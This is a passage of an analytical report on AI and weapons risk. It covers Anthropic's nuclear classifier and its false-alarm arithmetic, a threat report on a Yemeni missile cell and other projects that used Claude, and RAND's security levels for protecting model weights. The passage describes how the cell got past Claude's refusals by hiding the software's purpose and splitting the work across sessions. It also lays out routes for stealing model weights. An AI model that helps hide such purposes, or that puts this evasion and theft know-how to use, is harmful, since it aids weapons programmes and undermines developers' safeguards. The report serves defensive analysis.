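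Anthropic took the lack of false positives to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions, but the same post reports that when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these errors with hierarchical summarisation, a tool that reviews several flagged conversations together and so has more context.

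In real use, the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from members of Anthropic's own red team, who were running routine tests and did not know it was on. This was encouraging, and it was a fairer trial than the artificial prompts because the testers weren't writing for the classifier, though they weren't trying to hide from it either.

### Why most alerts would be false

Dangerous conversations are so rare that even a good classifier will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude's users hold 10 million conversations and 100 of them are of concern. A classifier that detects 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 95 conversations of concern and about 10,000 harmless ones.

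| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of concern | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 | 9,999,900 |

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are of concern, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, improving *d* hardly helps. Perfect detection would add only five real alerts to the 95. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. To confirm a rate that low, Anthropic would need to run more than 300,000 harmless conversations through the classifier without a single false alarm.

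The example overstates the number of false alarms because it applies the same false alarm rate to every conversation, when a classifier will rarely mistake a recipe for a weapons query. Suppose that only 10,000 of the 10 million conversations touch on nuclear subjects, including the 100 of concern, and that the classifier flags nothing else. With a false alarm rate of 3.6% on the harmless nuclear conversations, it would raise only about 360 false alerts, and about a fifth of all alerts would be real. The rate on harmless nuclear conversations is therefore the one to measure, and Anthropic was right to test on them, but it needed many more.

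A second review can also make the number of alerts manageable. If hierarchical summarisation dismissed 99% of the 10,000 false alerts and kept 95% of the real ones, about 100 false alerts and 90 real ones would remain, which a few people could read. But 10 of the 100 dangerous conversations would then go undetected, instead of five.

The share of traffic monitored matters more than either step. A classifier that monitored a tenth of all traffic and caught 95% of the dangerous conversations within it would catch 9.5% of all dangerous conversations. Anthropic has not published the percentage it monitored at launch. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* called it "a limited amount."

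A weapons project would need many conversations, which gives the classifier many chances to detect it. If the classifier monitored all of them and missed 5% at random, the chance of it missing five in a row would be about 1 in 3 million. But misses are unlikely to be random, because a user who finds an innocent-looking way to ask will keep asking that way. A near-total safeguard would have to catch such users, and the test didn't include any.

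### Whether Claude has any nuclear secrets to reveal

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the classifier may have nothing to protect. According to the institute's summary of her argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb as "both a magic trick and security theater."

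Anthropic's description of its training data gives her some support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies the model, lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and artificial data from other models. Anthropic's web crawler does not access pages that require a password. Classified weapons documents could still have leaked onto the open internet, but there is no reason to expect Claude to have learned from many of them.

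Her argument is weakest where it infers that a model that has no secrets can't help someone build a weapon. A model can combine public facts in ways that its sources did not, as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson give another example, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. Nobody built it, so his case leaves open whether public sources are enough. Allison and Herzog point out that AI companies train general-purpose models to be good at mathematics, programming and science because those skills sell, and that the same skills are useful for weapons. A model could therefore become useful for weapons work without anyone training it on secrets or intending it to help with a bomb. But they are predicting what models may be able to do and have not measured it.

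If they are right, the more useful Claude's help is to a weapons programme, the harder it may be for the classifier to spot. Claude is least likely to be useful on the secret details that an NNSA expert would recognise at once. It is more likely to save the programme time on software, simulation and fault-finding, which look like ordinary engineering.

History also supports the sceptics. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, 16 years before the release of ChatGPT, so a determined state does not need a chatbot to build a bomb. But North Korea spent decades on its programme and bought enrichment technology from Khan's network, and AI might shorten that work for the next state.

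Anthropic justifies the classifier largely by arguing that companies need to watch for dangerous technical knowledge as models become more capable. This is a reasonable argument for starting early. The partners took 16 months to get from the first tests to the announcement, so if they had waited for proof of danger, Claude might have gone another 16 months after that proof without a nuclear classifier. But an appeal to future models can justify almost any precaution, and today's evidence cannot refute it. The argument can be tested only if somebody regularly checks what new models can do and reports the results.

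The NNSA could probably settle much of the dispute, because it has tested Claude and knows the nuclear secrets. It could say whether Claude gave any meaningful help without revealing what the help was. Until it does, neither Khlaaf nor Anthropic can show whether the danger is real.

Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people gain access to models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets from public sources, governments may do better to concentrate on later steps than on restricting information. For nuclear weapons, the obvious later step is obtaining fissile material.

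### Nuclear testing in recent system cards

Anthropic's public reporting on nuclear risk has shrunk. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 had a section of less than a page on radiological and nuclear risks. In February 2026, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a conclusion on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which Anthropic grouped together at the time.

Later system cards focus on other dangers. Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 names chemical and biological weapons as the ones evaluated. The July card for Claude Opus 5 has thresholds for both but no section on nuclear risk. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of high-risk fields in which Fable 5.1 will not perform certain tasks.

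Anthropic may still be testing for nuclear risk without reporting it, and the NNSA's results would be secret anyway. The company may also have decided that biology deserves more attention, which would make sense given how hard fissile material is to get. But readers can now learn less about nuclear risk than about biological risk. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic states what level of chemical and biological weapons capability it is worried about, whether it thinks the model has reached that level, and which protections apply. Readers have no similar information for judging whether the nuclear classifier is still needed.

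### The partnership after the 2026 dispute

The nuclear work was vulnerable to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over other uses of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), the dispute reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a ballistic missile heading for the United States in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

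On 27 February 2026, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 4 March, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The designation prevents contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) found that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using the model. This mattered for the classifier because the Energy Department's national laboratories had helped build it.

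An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in early March that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. It is unclear from the public record whether the nuclear partnership survived that review. Taken literally, Trump's order would stop the NNSA from red teaming Claude, since its staff cannot test the model without using it. Anthropic could still run the classifier it already has.

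The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency separate from the NNSA, won an exception. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cites a New York Times report that the White House chief of staff personally approved the arrangement. But the dispute also affected the NSA, parts of which lost access to a newer model in June, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. Neither event reveals much about the NNSA's situation, except that it may depend on an individual decision rather than the general order.

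If the joint work has stopped, the classifier will become less reliable as models improve, because its indicators came from tests of models released in 2024. Anthropic can adjust it using real conversations, but cannot check the secret parts of the subject without the NNSA. The agency is now better equipped for this work. In 2026 it authorised its first cloud computing system for secret and restricted data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The system is for a government programme on AI in science, but a similar one could be used to test commercial models.

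### Other developers

Anthropic's classifier covers only Claude. When the company announced it, it promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. It remains unclear whether the other large developers have adopted it or now run an equivalent.

It would be easier to share the classifier with other developers than to give them the same working relationship with the government. Anthropic had a year of government red teaming before it built the classifier, and the NNSA has a limited number of experts. Zhang and Henderson expect private conversations with the government to work for a handful of big companies but not for the smaller ones that will reach the same capability later. They want the government to publish clear thresholds for when a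 model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, along with guidance on how to test for them. This would help developers that have no contact at the NNSA and make testing depend less on whether one company is on good terms with the president.

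## The Yemen missile cell and other weapons projects that used Claude

A filter for nuclear weapons conversations will not stop someone who wants help with the missile that would carry the warhead. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 contains the most detailed public evidence of people using AI for that kind of work. In it, Anthropic describes six projects that used Claude for conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. None involved work on a nuclear explosive. Anthropic reports a live firing only in the Yemen project.

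### Three missile programmes in northern Yemen

Anthropic tracks the Yemeni cell as GTG-87001 (the letters stand for Generative Threat Group, its label for people it catches abusing AI). The cell's three programmes were:

- a guided rocket with a cheap flight computer of the class used in phones, meant to home in on its target at the end of its flight
- a ballistic missile with several stages and a stated range goal above 2,000 km
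- a set of missile variants called R2000, one of which included a hypersonic glide vehicle

A ballistic missile burns its engines early and then coasts along an arc, so defenders can predict where it will land. A hypersonic glide vehicle, which few armed forces have, rides up on a rocket, separates, and glides to the target at more than five times the speed of sound. It can turn on the way, which makes it harder to shoot down.

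The list covers what the cell wanted, and the cell is known to have built much less. Anthropic reports a test of the guided rocket but no tests of the ballistic missile or the glide vehicle.

### Claude in place of software engineers

The cell used Claude mainly for guidance, navigation and control software. Navigation software estimates a vehicle's position and motion, guidance software works out the course to the target, and control software keeps the vehicle stable and steers it. The cell worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can write and run code in a user's files. There, the cell had Claude adapt an open-source autopilot to the flight computer, write and tune control software, and simulate flights.

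Anthropic concluded that Claude took the place of human software engineers. The members of the cell acted as team leaders. They ran several copies of Claude at once and told one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code.

The cell already had a rocket, a flight computer and people who understood both. Anthropic found that in all four of its weapons development cases, the actors used Claude to write software for hardware they already had and knew how to use. The autopilot was also freely available to anyone. Claude therefore supplied missing software for an existing project, and a group with no rocket would have gained little from the same software. Anthropic could see the software work but had a limited view of the rest of the programme.

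### The failed test and the offline toolkit

Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. The cell got past the safeguards by hiding the software's purpose and dividing the work so that no single session revealed that purpose.

Anthropic does not say how many of the cell's requests it blocked, but its report gives a figure for an Iranian user who was developing malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of that user's openly malicious requests, though the safeguards were less consistent when the purpose was less obvious. Even a high refusal rate can be misleading for a software project, because a refusal may delay the user by a few minutes, while a useful answer becomes a permanent part of the program. The Yemen cell, for example, got as far as a launch despite many refusals.

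That launch appears to have failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon, and it does not explain the failure, which could have come from Claude's software, the cell's hardware or how the two fitted together. Early rocket tests often fail even in well-funded programmes, so this failure is weak evidence of how good Claude's help was.

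Anthropic then banned the accounts it had linked to the cell. By that time the cell had built an offline simulation toolkit that needs neither Claude nor commercial engineering software such as MATLAB. A simulator lets engineers test flight software in thousands of simulated flights before they risk a rocket. The ban took away the cell's help with writing new code and diagnosing failures, but the cell kept its existing code and a way to test changes to it.

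Work produced through a false account can outlast the account, so it matters how quickly the developer detects misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 20 weeks of help and the developer has a 5% chance of catching it in any one week. The project then has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of finishing before it is caught. Doubling the weekly chance of detection to 10% cuts that to about 12%. Anthropic has not published how long the cell used Claude before the ban. The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026) gives the dates as December 2025 to August 2026, but that is the period covered by Anthropic's whole report.

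### Whether the cell was Houthi

Anthropic does not name the group behind the cell. Most press reports name the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls the capital, Sanaa, and much of northern Yemen. Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* treats this as an inference from the details, and Mediafax's *Anthropic* calls it a possibility. A month later, Raj's *Houthis used Claude to develop missiles, test-fired rocket* (2026) said that Anthropic "has admitted" the involvement of Houthi-linked actors, which is more than the company said.

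The inference is probably right, because a cell could hardly launch rockets in Houthi territory unless the Houthis at least tolerated it. The National also describes networks that smuggle missiles and drone components to the Houthis by land and sea, which could explain where the cell got its hardware. But the evidence does not show whether the cell's members were Houthi officers, contractors or foreign advisers.

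If the cell was Houthi, it belonged to a force that already had long-range missiles, so Claude's role is easy to overstate. TVN24's *Huti użyli modelu AI do budowy rakiet*, a Polish report based on a Daily Mail article, covers Houthi strikes on Riyadh airport in October 2026 that killed 14 people and injured more than 300. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether Claude played any part in the strikes, but claims that Claude taught the Houthis to build long-range missiles that can correct their course. The Houthis fired a ballistic missile at the same airport in November 2017, more than five years before Anthropic released Claude.

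### How missiles relate to nuclear weapons

Governments have controlled missile exports for decades because a missile can deliver a nuclear warhead. Seven of them founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* lists 35 members. Members agree to restrict exports of missiles that can carry a payload of 500 kg at least 300 km. Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explained in Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* that they chose 500 kg because a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon weighs about that much, and 300 km because it is the strategic distance in the most compact regions where they thought someone might use one.

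Complete missiles above this threshold and their major subsystems fall into Category I, the most tightly controlled group. According to the MTCR, these subsystems include rocket stages, engines and guidance systems. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting anything in Category I. They have more discretion over Category II, which includes missiles that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload.

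The Yemeni cell's range goal of 2,000 km was almost seven times the MTCR figure of 300 km. Anthropic does not give the missile's payload, so outsiders can't tell which MTCR category it would fall into. But a missile can carry more over a shorter distance, and one that carried a few hundred kilograms for 2,000 km could probably carry 500 kg for 300 km.

Under the MTCR's *guidelines for transfer*, governments should scrutinise the technology for designing and producing a listed item as closely as the item itself, as far as their laws allow. They should also require a licence for unlisted goods if officials have warned the exporter that the goods may be for a missile that delivers weapons of mass destruction. An exporter who already knows the goods are for such a missile should notify the authorities. These rules suit a company that sells rocket parts to customers it knows, but they are much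 harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, because the developer may not learn what a customer is building until the software exists.

The MTCR's record is mixed. The Arms Control Association credits it with helping to end the Condor II missile, a joint project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq. But Iran and North Korea still deployed missiles with ranges above 1,000 km and became suppliers themselves. Like the nuclear controls, the regime has worked best against countries that were willing to give up their programs.

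The kind of help Claude gave the cell has limited value for nuclear delivery. Homing guidance matters most for a conventional warhead, which has to land within metres of its target, whereas a nuclear warhead that misses by a kilometre can still destroy much of a city. A nuclear missile needs software to keep it stable and roughly on course, but it also needs reliable stage separation and a warhead that survives re-entry, and proving those takes flight tests. A state that already has fissile material could make better use of Claude's help than the Yemeni cell, since it could afford many more tests, but it would probably need the help less because it has its own engineers.

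### Five projects in China and Russia

| Project | What Claude did | How far the work went |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm, Russia | Wrote coordination, targeting and guidance software | Simulation, with code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| Air-defence suppression, China | Built about 16 software modules | 12 versions of the software |
| Anti-torpedo system, China | Drafted a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages | Documents and parts of the control software |
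| Procurement, Russia | Found suppliers, drafted price requests and tender papers | Correspondence about orders, one of them described as already shipped |
| Directed-energy weapons, China | Gathered public information on microwave weapons and their makers | Briefings intended for senior officials |

The drone team designed its system to attack without human approval. A small onboard language model could select targets, including people, and order the drone to detonate. The team trained its image recognition on Ukrainian combat footage and repeatedly used a point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as its demonstration target. Anthropic thinks the members were freelancers rather than a Russian state unit. They claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this.

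Of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the drone team, eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. Anyone who reviewed those eight on their own would have found nothing wrong, because the only sign of a problem was their link to the ninth.

The Chinese air-defence software calculated what an opponent's radars could detect, ranked targets and assigned jamming aircraft to them. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases, missile batteries and a command bunker. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences. Shortages of rocket motors or machine tools would not hold back a software project like this. However, Claude may only have saved the user time, since China has plenty of programmers.

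The two remaining Chinese projects involved a lot of paperwork. The anti-torpedo user had Claude criticise the proposal as a hostile expert and then improve the next draft, which shortened the usual wait for human reviewers. The directed-energy user claimed to lead a team of three that wrote defence intelligence briefings. One of the team's aims was to identify the supplier of a component in a foreign microwave weapon so that China could copy or counter the weapon. The sources were public, and the value came from combining them.

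### Why procurement requests look harmless

The Russian procurement manager bought goods with both civilian and military uses. The list included German sensors that measure magnetic fields, several thousand solar wafers for use in space, and oxygen equipment for aircrews. European rules blocked direct supply of some of these goods to Russia, so the manager looked for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong. Claude helped find suppliers, write emails in three languages and compare prices for about 40 items per tender.

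Thousands of honest businesses make the same requests every day. A hospital may need a magnetic sensor, and an importer may have good reasons to buy through Hong Kong. The combination of product, buyer, route and final user can make a purchase an offence even when each is innocent on its own. A system that judges one message at a time can't detect that combination.

Some invented numbers show how much the combination matters. Suppose that one business user in about 100,000 is buying for a sanctioned weapons maker, so the odds are 1 to 100,000. Suppose also that there are five warning signs, each ten times as common among such buyers as among honest ones. If the signs are independent, the odds after *n* of them are

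10ⁿ to 100,000.

One sign leaves the odds at 1 to 10,000, too low to justify a ban. Three signs bring them to 1 to 100, and all five make them even. Real signs are not independent, since an honest trader who ships through Hong Kong may show several at once, so five signs would be weaker evidence than these odds suggest. But the example shows why a developer has to connect messages across weeks and accounts. David Reis of Alice, an AI security company, similarly told The National that actions that would not raise suspicion on their own make a user easier to catch once investigators know of several.

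Claude eventually helped the procurement manager draft briefings for the manager's director that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. This makes the case less discouraging than Anthropic's description of the requests as "individually mundane" suggests. People running a large purchasing operation have to explain it to those who fund it, and a developer that sees those explanations has much better evidence than a list of price enquiries.

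### Regional blocks, bans, shared intelligence and classifiers

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia, yet five of the six projects came from there. Regional blocks rely largely on signs of a user's location, which a determined user can disguise. They probably stop casual users, although nobody can count the people who gave up. They also give Anthropic a simple reason to ban someone, since it is usually easier to show that a user is in an unsupported country than to prove what a document is for. Anthropic banned the anti-torpedo account for breaking its rules on both location and weapons.

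Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the actor behind a weapons development project. It believes these bans shut down each operation. But the company can only ban accounts it knows about, and the virologists' reseller platform was back within days of being banned. After the procurement and directed-energy cases, Anthropic added monitoring to catch the same people opening new accounts.

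Sharing intelligence may be the most useful of these responses, because it brings in people who can do more than close an account. Anthropic gave information on the Yemeni cell to public and private partners, and told other AI companies when an actor had also used their systems. In the past, governments and United Nations panels often had to reconstruct weapons programmes from recovered hardware. An AI company may notice a project while the weapon is still only a design. If it tells a government, the government has time to look for the suppliers of the motors and electronics, where missile export controls are more effective.

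Anthropic has also launched classifiers to detect and block requests related to weapons development and high-yield explosives. It introduced them after finding the misuse, according to *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), by its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities. The team expects the classifiers to be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses. This overlap is likely to be a bigger problem than it was for the nuclear classifier, since far more people work on drones, autopilots and satellites than on anything close to a nuclear weapon. Anthropic did not publish detection or false alarm rates when it announced the new classifiers.

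Reis doesn't expect a "magic switch" to make powerful AI completely safe. He thinks security will come from several layers, some of which his company sells, so he has a financial interest in this view. The Yemeni case partly supports him, because refusals and bans each worked only in part and the cell kept its simulator.

### How strong the evidence is

Everything known about the six projects comes from Anthropic. Newspapers repeated its account, added context and in some cases named the Houthis, but none has shown that it examined the cell's conversations or its rocket. Anthropic has good reasons to withhold the transcripts, which could help other weapons builders and reveal how the company catches them. Outsiders therefore have to take its descriptions on trust.

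Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published the report, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story. Describing Claude as doing the work of an engineering team could make the product look impressive, and describing how Anthropic caught the culprits makes the company look responsible. Admitting that Claude helped a missile cell, that some safeguards failed and that the cell kept a working toolkit does neither. These admissions are therefore the most credible part of the account, and the estimates of how much Claude helped deserve more caution.

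Anthropic judged the uplift in these cases but did not measure it, because nobody can run an uplift study on a clandestine missile cell. Anthropic's simulated drone tests show that stronger models write better guidance software, but its Frontier Red Team states that "we do not measure uplift directly" and that materials and manufacturing remain an important constraint. The same team writes that real actors have been "successfully using models for this kind of work." That is fair if success means producing software, but the Yemeni case is not evidence of success in producing a weapon.

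The six cases also can't show how common such projects are. Anthropic chose them as notable and novel examples and warns that they are not typical misuse. It could only choose from the projects it had caught, and it is least likely to catch the people who are best at hiding. The number of weapons projects using Claude could be close to six or many times higher.

Independent missile engineers could narrow the uncertainty about uplift without publishing anything dangerous. They could review the cell's conversations confidentially and estimate how long a competent programmer with the same free autopilot would have needed to do the work without Claude. If it would have taken a few weeks, Claude was mainly a convenience to the cell. If it would have taken years, or if nobody in northern Yemen could have done it at all, then blocking even part of the work was very valuable.

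## Protecting model weights from theft by states

Anthropic could ban the Yemeni missile cell because Claude was running on computers that Anthropic controlled. It could not cut off a state that stole Claude's weights, and the state could retrain its copy to stop refusing weapons work. Anthropic might not notice the theft for years and could not undo it.

Stealing a model would also save a state the cost of training one. RAND (2024) cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). At that price, a weapons programme could generate a billion tokens, or about 750 million words, for less than $5,000. It would still need some advanced chips and the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), which RAND thinks a thief might infer from the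 weights.

RAND reports that at least one leading model, and arguably two, has leaked irreversibly, citing leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. It also warns that the most capable intruders usually go undetected for years, so the lack of known thefts by states is weak evidence that none have happened.

The value of stolen weights depends on who steals them. China already trains strong models of its own. North Korea probably can't, but RAND cites estimates that it spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, and a stolen model could give its missile engineers help they couldn't get at home. A stolen model falls behind as its developer releases better ones, but this matters less to a weapons programme than to a business, because software that can guide a missile this year will still be able to in three years.

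### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

The SL1 to SL5 scale comes from RAND's report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff from leading AI companies. They compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them in the real world.

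Four of the categories are common in ordinary computer security: unauthorised code, stolen credentials, flaws in access controls, and gaps that bypass the main defences, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine. The experts largely agreed on how feasible these attacks were. Another category is specific to AI and includes distillation, and the experts mainly agreed that nobody knew how feasible those attacks were. They disagreed most about the other four, which cover eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical intrusion, the supply chain, and human intelligence (bribery, extortion and spies who get themselves hired). Strong defences in one category do not make up for a gap in another.

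RAND divided attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matched a security level to each. Each security level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
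| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that resists copying, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, verified hardware, highly trusted suppliers, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

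The OC classes describe operations rather than countries. A leading state can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones, so the protection a developer needs depends on how much the state wants that developer's model.

The experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then assigned the defence against each attack to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company could meet SL3 in full without having any specific defence against those eight.

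The top levels require more independent layers, which makes them much harder to breach. If an intruder had an even chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through 1 attempt in 4, four would let through 1 in 16, and eight 1 in 256. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. A bribed administrator or a compromised chip might defeat several at once, which is why so many of the SL5 measures concern staff and hardware.

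RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5, the highest security level, than for the levels below it. It describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" their attackers, but SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations." Even a developer that achieved SL5 would therefore not have near-total protection.

### What SL5 would require

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible." It suggested that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community. RAND left out measures that depended on new research, so the main obstacles were engineering, cost and willingness.

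The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, is trying to have the measures ready in time. Its participants, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, include decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, one of the leaders said the aim was to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), sets the target at 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on what developers must start years ahead, such as buildings and chips, so that a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

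Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion. Their defence starts with a network that is not connected to the internet. The weights are kept on this network in "weight enclaves", each within a single building, where only tested and cryptographically signed code can run. The rooms have no windows or wireless devices, and shielding keeps radio signals from leaking out. Staff enter through chambers with interlocking doors, and two people with the highest clearance must always be present.

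Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running by making them readable only inside a protected part of the chip. Normally, a computer has to decrypt data to work on it, and anyone who controls the machine can copy the data at that moment. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as the next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial chip makers do not claim that their chips resist physical attacks. New hardware security features take years to develop, so developers have to ask for them long before they need them.

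A spy who alters a chip at the factory could defeat every protection that relies on that chip. Under the draft standard, developers would test samples of their AI chips before accepting delivery and inspect critical parts, for example with X-rays. They would also buy network encryption devices from two suppliers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the data. Training data also needs checking, because outsiders can plant material in it that makes a model misbehave. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a separate area for screening, but they admit that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

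The draft has five tiers of vetting and monitoring for staff, and the top tier includes verified interviews with the employee and their references. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest a private company can get to a government security clearance, but they leave open whether it is close enough.

The biggest limitation is that a completely isolated network cannot serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues envision a company that uses AI to do much of its research, which might make the model more valuable in the laboratory than on sale. RAND, too, exempted models in public use from complete isolation, and called for special hardware that could answer customers' questions without exposing the weights. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still lists a tamper-proof module for weights among the things someone needs to design and build.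 SL5 is therefore a plan for protecting a model before its release. Once customers can reach the model over the internet, the developer has to give up complete isolation, the most important protection in the plan.

### Limiting the data that can leave

Weights are very large and most answers are small. A developer can exploit the difference by installing hardware that limits how fast data can leave the enclave. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the limit is *r* bytes per second, copying them out takes at least

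*T* = *S*/*r* seconds.

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. If outbound traffic were limited to 1 megabyte a second, copying the model out would take about 12 days. At a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, it would take about 3 years. A thief who used the whole limit would crowd out legitimate traffic and attract attention. Using only a tenth of the 10-kilobyte limit would take about 32 years.

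This defence is attractive because it works even if nobody notices the theft. A limit of 10 kilobytes a second also leaves enough bandwidth for research, since it allows about 1,700 words of plain text each second. But sending 50 words a second to each of a million customers would take about 300 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could remove a terabyte in less than an hour. The developer could set a smaller limit on each server, but a thief who controlled several servers could take a different part of the model from each.

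This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about the idea. Some called it an extremely useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, which fits a research laboratory. Others thought it ineffective and very disruptive, which fits a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues say the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. At 10 kilobytes a second, copying out a model a tenth of the size would take about four months instead of three years.

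Limiting how much data can leave over the network does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. It also does not stop people with access from using the model for weapons work or training another model on its answers.

It also does not protect the developer's research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the methods developers use to build better models. These can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and a 100-kilobyte technical note could be sent under the limit in ten seconds. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, two years of secret improvements are worth an eightfold increase in computing power.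 A country with plenty of chips, such as China, might gain more from stealing the methods, while North Korea would probably gain more from a finished model.

### Where developers stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, they can probably resist criminals and terrorists, but not a leading intelligence agency. The estimate comes from outside the companies and is not an audit. Gekker and colleagues say the field still has to develop protocols for auditing AI companies.

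Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model in May 2025. The standard covered criminal groups, terrorists and most insiders, but excluded the most sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company, such as a state that wants a model for its weapons programme. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set a "High" security standard without saying which attackers it should stop.

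A break-in at Anthropic in October 2026 gives some evidence of how these defences work in practice. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* recounts how the startup Cathedral tested Anthropic's systems under a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. After Cathedral's human researchers had failed for several days, its AI agents got in within 12 hours through another company's business software. They reached sales, personnel and IT systems, but not source code or model weights. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day.

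The business systems did not lead straight to the weights, which is a good sign. But Cathedral is a small startup that told Anthropic what it had done, and a state would have more people, more time and no reason to report anything. The agents also read meeting transcripts and internal messages, which can easily include a company's research methods. By Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' standards, reading these could be a serious breach even though the weights were safe.

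### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos

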